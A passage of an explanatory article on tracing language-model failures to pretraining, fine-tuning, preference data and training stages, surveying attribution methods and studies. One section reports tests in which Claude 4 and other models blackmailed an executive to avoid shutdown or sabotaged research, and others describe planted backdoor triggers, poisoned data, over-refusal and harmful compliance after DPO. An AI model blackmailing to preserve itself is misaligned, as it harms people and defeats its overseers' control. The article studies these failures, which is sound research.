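½ [f(A,2) − f(A,1) + f(B,2) − f(B,1)].

If the two differences inside a bracket disagree strongly, the stages interact, and it's better to report all four scores than either average.

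The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, each on a scale from −1 to 1. One was a form of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Both base models scored near zero on it (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), while the versions their developers had fine-tuned scored −0.32 and 0.50. Someone comparing only these checkpoints would attribute the bias to fine-tuning in both cases. But after the swap, most models built on OLMo still had negative scores and most built on T5 still had positive ones, so the base model largely determined the direction in which fine-tuning moved the bias.

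To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's bias scores as a point and tested whether the points group by base model or by fine-tuning data. For each model, the silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to models in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The base model therefore mattered more, but even its groups were loose, since a score of 1 would mean perfectly separate groups. With a more detailed set of bias scores, the grouping by data was statistically significant too.

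The conclusion that pretraining is the main source of these biases needs qualification. The experiment explains why the two model families differ, but it doesn't show that either would be biased without fine-tuning. Both base models were close to neutral on belief bias, so by the counterfactual definition fine-tuning is also an origin of that bias. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the swap isolates the effect of the whole base model, not of its pretraining text alone.

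The design may also have understated the effect of fine-tuning. To save money, the team used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters, and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. However, the same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

### Skipping and reordering stages

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the sequence of stages instead. Every sequence began with SFT. Some ended there, while others continued with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares each rollout with its group's average), or both in either order. The training data were survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly choose different answers. The researchers varied each group's share of the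 answers from 0% to 100%.

When models answered directly, all five training paths made them more one-sided than their data on the questions the training covered. The effect was weakest when DPO came before GRPO and much stronger when the order was reversed. No comparison along a single path could have revealed this difference.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues measured how well each kind of stage removes a preference the model already has. They started with 11 Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Another round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought all of them close to neutral. DPO on balanced data left them near where they had started, and some of the paths with GRPO could not restore balance with any data mixture.

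If a finished model has a strong political preference and its DPO data are balanced, an earlier stage could still be the source, because DPO may have left the preference almost unchanged. If the last stage was instead SFT with many examples on the topic, those examples are a better place to look. This holds for multiple-choice opinion questions and may not extend to open-ended behaviour.

The length of one stage can determine whether the next one fails. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compared runs of the same reinforcement learning started from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the SFT data. Training from the first and last checkpoints eventually collapsed. The last checkpoint scored higher than the middle one before reinforcement learning began, but the mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates was about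 five times larger. Stopping SFT earlier would have prevented the last checkpoint's collapse, but someone who looked only at the stage where it occurred would have searched for the cause in the reward.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive is having an affair and will shut it down that afternoon. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of 100 samples and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%.

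Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause. They considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Some other part of post-training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had not covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves.

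They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, but in the blackmail test the model has an inbox and can take actions. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as the AI in such a story would. That AI often behaves badly because pretraining text contains a lot of science fiction.

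One piece of evidence is that, in a related test where the model can sabotage cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

The team also tried to change the expectations formed in pretraining. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The stories did not target blackmail. The team then fine-tuned the model on generic chats and compared it with one that had not been trained on the stories. The stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. In a larger experiment, training on both stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

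Other experiments changed the example answers. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts from very similar scenarios, all showing the AI behaving well, lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and using almost three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

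A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as the largest of these, which had about 85 million. In the smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI never has to choose whether to misbehave. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model and trained them all with reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The versions that had trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout, though the version that hadn't also improved.

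### Which results concern the origin?

According to the third explanation, pretraining introduced the behaviour and safety training failed to remove it. These two claims need different evidence.

In the experiment that best tests the gap in safety training, the researchers changed the reinforcement learning by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the same harmful user requests. The model improved faster on the misbehaviour tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. The improvement was small but significant. Because the t‍ools and system prompts changed together, either could be responsible.

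The fine-tuning results complicate this account. If the gap was a lack of examples with tools, 10,000 examples of good behaviour in almost the same situation should have closed it, but they barely helped. The advice dataset worked far better, although it consisted only of chats. Whether the examples explained why an action was right seems to have mattered most. This is useful for fixing the model, but it is weak evidence about where the blackmail came from, because good advice data might reduce blackmail under any of the three explanations.

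The story experiment is relevant to the role of pretraining because it shows that text in the style of pretraining documents can change how the model later acts. But the experiment added good stories rather than removing bad ones, and a model might respond to the new stories even if its readiness to blackmail came from somewhere else.

Changing the name shows that some of the safety training is tied to the character called Claude. This fits the third explanation, but we would expect the same result if capability training had made the model ruthless and safety training had restrained only Claude.

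The weakest step is the argument against the first two explanations. Kutasov and colleagues reject them partly because behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it left out the capability training suspected in the second explanation. The article does not report measuring blackmail after each of Claude 4's own stages or rerunning reinforcement learning without the capability tasks, which together would be a direct test.

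Anthropic's original results also give some support to a shared cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of samples and GPT-4.1 in 80%, so a mistake specific to Anthropic's training can't fully explain the behavior. The shared cause could be the similar web text that the companies' models learned from, but their post-training probably has much in common too. GPT-4o blackmailed in only 15% of samples and Qwen3-235B in 9%, so similar web text does not by itself make a model blackmail.

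The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from outside Anthropic. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that Itzhak and colleagues had considered too expensive, the reverse of cross-tuning. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text about AI, and later gave them all the same SFT and DPO. Each model chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad one. The added documents about AI described situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

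| Pretraining text about AI | Bad choices, related questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI is a true ablation, and it lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 and 18 points. Ordinary writing about AI is therefore one origin of these choices in the base model. Post-training reduced the differences between models but did not eliminate them. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

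Investigators should be cautious about extrapolating from base models, because the model trained with extra documents about badly behaved AIs was the worst before post-training but did better afterwards than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later stages.

They trained each variant only once, at about 20,000 GPU-hours per run, and used no reinforcement learning. Choosing between two written options is also very different from sending a threatening email. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether such effects last, including one study in which they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason. Pretraining text probably contributed to Claude 4's blackmail, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it was "largely responsible".

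### Faults that reinforcement learning inherits

Reinforcement learning can also leave a fault in place because the base model gives it too little to work with. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, looked for the points in a rollout where this happens. They searched the rollouts of trained models for short phrases that go with wrong answers. For a phrase g, they computed

a(g) = P(the answer is correct, given that the rollout contains g).

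In OLMo 2 1B, trained on GSM8K's school math problems, the phrase "Let's recheck" had a value of only 5.6%. Such phrases appeared in about 7% of rollouts late in training, and those rollouts succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. The phrase marks a point from which the model rarely recovers, but it doesn't cause the failure.

Overall accuracy rose from 0.2% to 47% during training, but the share of rollouts that reached such points stayed between 5% and 7%. Wang and Chen attribute this to the model rarely succeeding from these points, which leaves it few successful attempts to learn from. Yet for 46% of the affected questions, another rollout in the same group answered correctly, so the model could often solve the problem in a way that avoided the difficulty.

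They then searched OLMo 2's pretraining and midtraining data for exact matches to the phrases and collected 35 million tokens of surrounding text. They trained the base model on this text and repeated the reinforcement learning. They also trained a control model on an equal amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The table gives OLMo 2 1B's final accuracy with the extra text added either before or after midtraining. The mixed tasks combine mathematics with common sense and general knowledge.

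| Extra text | GSM8K, added before | Mixed tasks, added before | GSM8K, added after | Mixed tasks, added after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 43.2 | 59.3 | 52.6 |
| Found with neutral phrases | 36.2 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| Found with failure phrases | 38.2 | 45.8 | 60.6 | 51.5 |

The headline gain of 2.0 points on GSM8K is measured against the control. The gain over no extra text is only 0.8 points. With three runs per condition and a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8, so the first gain is fairly convincing and the second could easily be chance. Across all the mathematics and mixed-task experiments, text chosen from failures beat the control in 10 of 11 settings. If the settings were independent, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but several share a model or a set of retrieved text.

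These gains don't establish that the base model lacked that text. The GSM8K failure phrases were already common in the midtraining data, with a median of 57,000 matching documents each. After the extra training, the model wrote "Let's recheck" more than three times as often, but its success rate in those rollouts rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. The control text raised the success rate from the difficult points by a similar amount. Wang and Chen accept that they can't attribute the accuracy gain to those points alone.

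Missing skills responded better. In rollouts where Qwen3-4B wrote "the inverse of A", its success rate rose from 0% to 49.9%. But the number of such rollouts also rose from 56 to 2,219, so many of the later ones may have involved easier problems. Still, if an operation never succeeds during reinforcement learning, that suggests the fault arose before that stage. An investigator can check by sampling many continuations from the same point with the checkpoint saved before reinforcement learning. If none succeeds, the investigator should search the text and example answers from earlier training.

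## Tracing a failure to pretraining text and example answers

Once investigators have traced a failure to supervised fine-tuning or pretraining, they need to find the examples responsible, perhaps a few hundred among millions. They can still use the counterfactual test, which means removing an example, retraining, and checking whether the failure becomes rarer. Testing every fine-tuning example for Olmo 3 Think once would take 2.27 million reruns, so researchers estimate the results instead, which is called training data attribution. Methods that use little compute look for training text that resembles the failure, while methods that use more try to predict what would happen without that text. All of them produce candidate examples that someone still has to test by retraining.

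### Searching for the words

Searching the training text takes very little effort and occasionally reveals the source of a failure. For example, Tülu 3 refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13. When Murray and colleagues searched its fine-tuning data for the phone's name, they found several examples of an assistant declining to give technical details about it. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions about the phone instead of requests for confidential information.

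Searching pretraining text takes more engineering. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches all the training data of an OLMo 2 model, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The team sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a program can look up any phrase in a few steps, like a word in a dictionary.

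OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which favours long and unusual wording. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by BM25, a search-engine score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with no GPUs and 40 terabytes of fast disk.

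Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes, since the model might have written the same sentence without them. Exact matching also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where each new name breaks the match. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

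Many failures also have no distinctive wording. A habit of writing code when nobody asked for it may come from thousands of examples that don't share a single sentence.

### Searching for the behaviour

Similarity search can find examples that share no words with the failing prompt or answer. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The search then ranks texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the vector of the failing prompt or answer. Murray and colleagues found that vectors for whole prompts mix up subject and style, so their tool TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) compares short descriptions instead.

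To prepare, a language model writes ten descriptions of every prompt in the fine-tuning data and ten of every answer. For Tülu 3's 940,000 examples, that makes nearly 19 million. TURF embeds them all and groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. This is the expensive part, but one pass serves every later investigation. For each failing answer, TURF then takes four steps:

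1. A language model describes the answer in ten ways without seeing the rubric. Another model, which does see the rubric, picks the three descriptions most responsible for the failure. A single judge with the rubric tended to produce useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
2. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
3. It looks up the prompts that went with those answers and counts how often each cluster of prompt features appears.
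4. It describes the failing prompt in the same way and names the feature with the highest count as the suspected trigger.

SURF had found that Tülu 3 writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. TURF traced this to training prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 hits. A text search supported the lead. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

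Tülu 3 also sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. Here the top feature, a question about who created an AI model, had only 212 hits, because the data contain just 220 prompts about the model's identity. The lower count is still strong evidence, because such prompts make up 21% of the hits but 0.023% of the data, which makes them about 900 times as common among the hits as in the dataset. TURF doesn't adjust for a feature's overall frequency, so an investigator should always compare the count with it. If 80% of all prompts were in English, for example, "the query is in English" would get around 800 hits for almost any behaviour.

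In another case, Tülu 3 habitually denied true statements about inventions, such as that Franklin invented the lightning rod. It learned this from about 250 prompts in coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts designed to make the model less sycophantic by teaching it to push back against users. Those 250 prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers deny the premise. The model then denied true statements of the same form.

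### Changing the suspected examples

To test this explanation, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of the false-invention questions and of added questions about real inventions with correct answers. The models denied real inventions less often when trained on fewer false-invention questions or more questions about real inventions. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so correcting the fault did little to weaken the intended behaviour.

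The rest of coconot, beyond the 250 invention questions, also contributed to the failure. When the researchers left it out, the models contradicted users less in general and denied fewer true inventions. The rest of the dataset had evidently made the models more likely to deny things, and the invention questions taught them a kind of question to answer with a denial.

The result was even clearer in a simpler case, where Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples follow this pattern, and 93% of the answers to prompts with parts numbered 1 and 2 contain the phrase. Models trained on the same examples without the phrase never used it, so pretraining alone was not enough to cause it. Models trained on a mixture of both versions used it at rates that depended on the proportions.

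These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although the team had observed the failures in the final Tülu 3, after preference training and reinforcement learning. The ablations show that the examples cause the failure in a fine-tuned model, but not how much of the final model's failure rate comes from them, because the later stages change the strength of such triggers unpredictably. TURF also returns a trigger for any failure, even one that preference training introduced, so checking first that the failure occurs in the SFT checkpoint avoids searching the wrong dataset.

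### Using the model's own hidden states

An embedding model measures general similarity, but two texts that look alike to it may teach the model under investigation different things. Representation-based methods use that model's own hidden states instead. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from a direction v in the hidden states that goes with a trait such as malice. The simplest score for a training example with prompt x and answer y is v · a(x, y), where a is the hidden state. A more careful one is

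v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y′ is the answer the model would already give. An example that merely repeats the model's present behaviour then scores near zero, as it should, since the model has little to learn from it.

On 1,000 examples, the simple score took 57 seconds. The careful score took longer, 142 seconds, because the model first has to write its own answers. An influence function, a method that estimates the effect of removing an example, took 1,161 seconds, not counting a preparatory step that takes a lot of computation.

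Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistakes in mathematics. Training on such narrow material can make a model malicious in general. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced this effect substantially. Training only on the top 10–20% could make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset, so a small share of the examples caused much of the effect.

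The simple score sometimes failed completely on the mathematics dataset, presumably because a model that has not yet trained on a wrong calculation does not represent it as malicious. The score worked very well on ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written chats, raised the model's malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning it on only the 5% of examples that scored as safest resulted in a malice score of 0.8, and the model did equally well on a test of conversation.

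*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026) describes RepT, a method that starts from a single bad answer and needs no direction for the trait. RepT builds a signature for that answer and for each training example from two vectors at one layer of the model. One is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer, which shows how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their signatures and that of the bad answer. It normally uses the layer whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before.

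The researchers planted bad examples in small fine-tuning sets for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One set contained harmful answers. In another, the letters "TY" at the start of a prompt changed the sentiment of the answer. The remaining sets taught false facts, such as that the symbol for silver is Na. The table shows how many of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, across the three models. The researchers compared their method with six methods that use parameter gradients.

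| Planted examples | Share of the data | RepT | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 98–100% | 43–56% |
| Prompts starting with "TY" | 5% | almost 100% | 5–10% |
| False facts | 10% | 88–98% | 34–53% |

RepT was also fast. On Llama 2 7B trained with LoRA, it took 22 minutes, while influence functions took 20 hours. In that comparison, however, LESS, the best competing method on harmful answers, put planted examples in 85% of the top 100 places. That was twice its score in the main test on the same model, so the competitors' results evidently depend a great deal on the settings.

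These tests are also easier than a real investigation. The planted examples resembled each other and differed from the rest of the data, and a plain text search for "TY" would have found every example in the second set. Li and colleagues did not compare RepT with text search. They measured whether RepT finds the planted examples, which does not show how the model would change without them. The signature uses only the first token of the answer, so RepT may miss the source of a fault that appears late, such as a coding assistant's closing claim that all tests passed. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* compares hidden states in a similar way for preference pairs.

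### Estimating the effect of one example

Gradient matching estimates whether training on an example z would make the failing answer x more likely. The loss L is minus the log-probability of the text, and its gradient ∇L(z) gives how quickly the loss on z changes with each parameter. One small training step on z, with step size η, moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), which changes the loss on x by about −η∇L(x) · ∇L(z). If the two gradients point in similar directions, this change is negative, so training on z makes the failure more likely.

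This calculation needs a gradient with billions of entries for every example, so most methods compress the gradients or compute them only for LoRA's small matrices. The loss averages over tokens, so short answers tend to have larger gradients and rank higher regardless of their content. LESS reduces this distortion by using cosine similarity. In Li and colleagues' comparison, LESS took 34 minutes with LoRA but 140 hours when they trained all the parameters, while RepT took 26 minutes.

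A single step is also different from a whole training run. If thousands of other examples teach the same thing as z, removing z will hardly matter. Influence functions take account of this with a correction for the rest of the data:

influence of z on x = ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient for the failing answer (the test gradient), ᵀ turns it into a row so the product is a single number, and ∇L(z) is the training gradient. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average training loss curves as the parameters change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the loss curves steeply, changing a parameter would quickly raise the loss on other examples, so dividing by the curvature shrinks z's effect. A positive score means that removing z would make the failing answer less likely. Some papers put a minus sign in front because they measure the effect of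 giving z more weight.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 8 and 0.5, and the gradient for the failing answer is (2, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Gradient match | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| B | (0, 2) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2/0.5 = 4 |

Gradient matching ranks A first. But the rest of the data strongly constrain the first parameter, so removing B would change the loss on the failing answer eight times as much as removing A. With 1,000 training examples, removing B would raise that loss by about 4/1,000, which lowers the answer's probability by 0.4%.

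For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it exactly. The common K-FAC method treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices.

Influence functions can also rank examples by irrelevant details, because they measure each example's effect on every word of the failing answer. In one of Kowal and colleagues' tests, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The most prominent features in the most influential data concerned legal terms, tax relief and cooking. The researchers then replaced the test gradient with the gradient of the malice direction's activation. The top features now included conspiracy theories and crime, and removing the highest-ranked examples reduced malice more than removing those ranked highest by the original method. The new calculation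 takes as long as an ordinary influence function, but researchers must first find a direction for the failure.

### What training in stages breaks

The formula assumes that the final parameters minimise one fixed average loss, but no such loss exists for a model trained in several stages. Pretraining lowers the loss on web text, fine-tuning lowers it on example answers, and reinforcement learning raises a reward on rollouts that were not in any dataset beforehand. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions can't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of fine-tuning data, because they use only the final parameters.

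Even within one stage, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. H may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes its inverse nonexistent or meaningless. Damping, the usual fix, adds a constant λ to every curvature, but this can change the ranking. In the two-parameter example, A ranks above B once λ exceeds 7. With very strong damping, an influence function becomes gradient matching.

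The order of the data doesn't appear in the formula either, so an example gets the same score whether it came on the first day of training or the last. In the experiments on political opinions, swapping the order of DPO and GRPO changed how one-sided the models became, so the order of the stages can't be ignored. Some methods avoid both this problem and the need for convergence by tracking how the parameters change through the entire run. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes SOURCE, a version that needs less compute because it cuts the run into segments and treats the curvature and gradients as steady within each. An investigator could in principle match the segments to the stages.

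Another approach extends the formula to two stages. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) introduced the idea, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models whose parameters all change in fine-tuning. They treat fine-tuning as a search for low loss close to the base model, with a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance from the base model's parameters. Up to a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining text z on the fine-tuned model's answer x is then

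∇L(x)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the two stages and I is the identity matrix. Reading from the right, z shifts the base model's parameters, and fine-tuning passes on part of the shift. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the share passed on is α/(h + α). With α = 1, a curvature of 9 leaves 10% of the shift and a curvature of 0.25 leaves 80%. Fine-tuning thus erases the effect of pretraining text mainly where the example answers strongly constrain the model.

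The two-stage formula traced facts better than the one-stage version on Bao and colleagues' own benchmark. But they add the penalty afterwards as an assumption, since actual fine-tuning doesn't include it. To save time, they also use similarity search to choose which texts to score, so they never score a text that influenced the model but doesn't resemble the question. The formula covers training only up to and including fine-tuning, while a typical chat model also goes through preference training and reinforcement learning.

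### Attribution at the scale of pretraining

*TiKMiX* (2025) recounts that Anthropic researchers applied influence functions to models with 50 billion parameters in 2023, but scoring every text in a pretraining corpus still takes too much computation. *TiKMiX* instead estimates the joint influence of whole domains, and *GRASP* (2026) predicts the effect of whole subsets. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the tools easier to obtain by releasing an open-source library that includes SOURCE and TrackStar, another approximation of influence.

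*STRIDE* (2026) compares attribution scores with the measured effects of changing the training data. The experiment used four models, the largest with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion training tokens, and 256 subsets of the pretraining data for each. For the largest model, scores based on word overlap had a correlation of only 0.09 with the measured effects. Similar wording is therefore a very poor guide to influence, at least in pretraining. STRIDE's method did better and took 9.9 hours on that model, but Olmo 3's pretraining text is more than 300 times as large as that model's.

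Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influence functions find the right kind of text. They trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences that showed a particular point of grammar. Removing negative sentences with words like "anymore", for example, lowered accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54%, close to guessing, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the model had learned the construction from those sentences. They then counted how many of the ten texts that the influence functions ranked highest came from the removed set.

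The best influence method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only about 50% for negation and for certain questions, and 30% for words like "himself". BM25 found the right sentences for "himself" every time, because the word itself identifies them. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other categories. K-FAC was the most reliable influence method overall, and plain gradient matching was the weakest.

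The researchers computed all these scores from a correct and an incorrect version of the same sentence, subtracting the influence on one from the influence on the other. When they used only the correct sentence, the rankings stayed much the same for "There are few cars" and for questions, but the method no longer worked well for negation and "himself". Someone tracing a failure can often make a pair of correct and incorrect versions by writing the answer the model should have given.

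Facts were harder to trace. The model knew some facts only when it had trained on sentences naming both the subject and the answer. For those facts, such sentences made up at most 35% of the top ten texts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, most of the top texts mentioned only one of the two, and many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes the fragments to the way it rescaled the gradients. The texts with a single name may have been real influences, because a model can guess a capital partly from how often it has read the city's name. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) supports this possibility, noting that influential passages often don't state the fact, though this becomes less common in larger models.

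Retraining a model without an unexpected text can show whether that text mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the grammatical construction being tested. This lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so at least some of this indirect evidence had helped the model. All these models are tiny by current standards. For a model the size of Olmo 3, the practical approach is to search all the text for likely sources, estimate the influence of a shortlist, and retrain a smaller model without the best candidates.

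### Examples that work only together

Ranking training examples by their individual influence can miss an origin of a failure even if every score is correct. Removing one of the 250 false-invention questions from Tülu 3's data would hardly change the model, because the other 249 train the same behavior. Each question's influence is therefore close to zero, although together the questions are an origin of the failure.

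Examples can also depend on each other in the opposite way, with two sets having a large effect together but little effect separately. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which a user called Michael asked for bird names and got ones that went out of use after the 19th century. When Michael later asked about other subjects, the model took on a 19th-century persona in only 8% of its answers. Adding 20,000 harmless examples, in which other users got bird names still in use today, raised this to 72%, and the persona rarely appeared in answers to anyone else. Training on the modern names alone had almost no effect.

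To see how this can happen, let b be the part of the old-fashioned style that the model associates with being asked about birds, and n the part it associates with the name Michael. The examples with old bird names require only that b + n = 1, and training favours a large b because the task is more prominent in the prompt than the name. A question about another subject contains the name but not the task, so the persona hardly appears. Adding the examples with modern names requires b = 0, so n = 1. Clarke and colleagues' statistical model works on the same principle, but it doesn't explain why training on enough of the original examples sometimes works without contrasting ones.

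Both sets of bird names are origins of the persona under the counterfactual definition, since removing either one nearly eliminates it. Yet the modern names would look harmless to anyone reading them, and testing the old names alone would have made those seem harmless too. Clarke and colleagues found similar effects with other traits, including misaligned behaviour, and in a small image classifier. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the datasets to produce these effects, so it's unclear how often they arise by accident in ordinary fine-tuning data.

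In the Tülu 3 ablation, by contrast, adding correct examples made the failure rarer because those examples contained the trigger. Questions about real inventions have the same form as the false ones, so they teach the model not to deny something because of the question's form alone. The modern bird names came without the name Michael, so adding them made the name a better predictor of the old style. An investigator who adds clean data to dilute a suspected trigger should therefore make sure that the data contains the trigger. When testing suspected examples by removing them, it is safer to remove whole groups of similar examples and leave the rest of the training mixture in place.

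## Tracing a failure to preference data or a reward signal

When a model learns a failure from example answers, some of those answers usually show it, and an investigator can search for them. Preference data is harder to search because the model learns from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, so a preferred answer can look faultless and still teach a bad habit. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so the cause may be the scores its answers received rather than any text.

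### What a preference pair teaches

For a single pair, DPO moves the parameters in the direction

β × w × [∇log π(preferred answer) − ∇log π(rejected answer)].

As before, β controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. The weight w starts at ½ for every pair and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. The term in brackets is a difference, so whatever the two answers share largely cancels.

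This can make a plain text search misleading. Suppose that, in 100,000 pairs, the phrase "I have checked this" appears in 40% of the preferred answers and 40% of the rejected ones, while "as an expert" appears in 3% of the preferred answers and 1% of the rejected ones. A search of the preferred answers finds the first phrase 13 times as often, but only the second helps distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. A better method is to count the pairs in which only one answer has the feature. The test for paired prompts, (b − c)/√(b + c), works here too. If "as an expert" never appears in both answers of a pair, then it appears only in the preferred answer in b = 3,000 pairs and only in the rejected answer in c = 1,000. The result is about 32, far beyond what chance would produce.

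Counting works for phrases, length or layout, but a tendency such as complying with harmful requests has no fixed wording, so investigators need another way to measure how two answers differ.

### Harmful requests with a word limit

In a 2026 study for Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used a model's hidden states to trace a failure to preference data. Nobody had planted this failure. When a user asks OLMo 2 7B to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refuses, both after SFT and after DPO. If the user adds "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT checkpoint still refuses every time, but the DPO checkpoint complies in 95 of 100 answers.

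The researchers measured the failure by sampling 100 answers to each of 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the answers were harmful. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply from SFT to DPO, but only when the prompt had a formatting instruction. The increase was even larger in the 32B version of OLMo 2.

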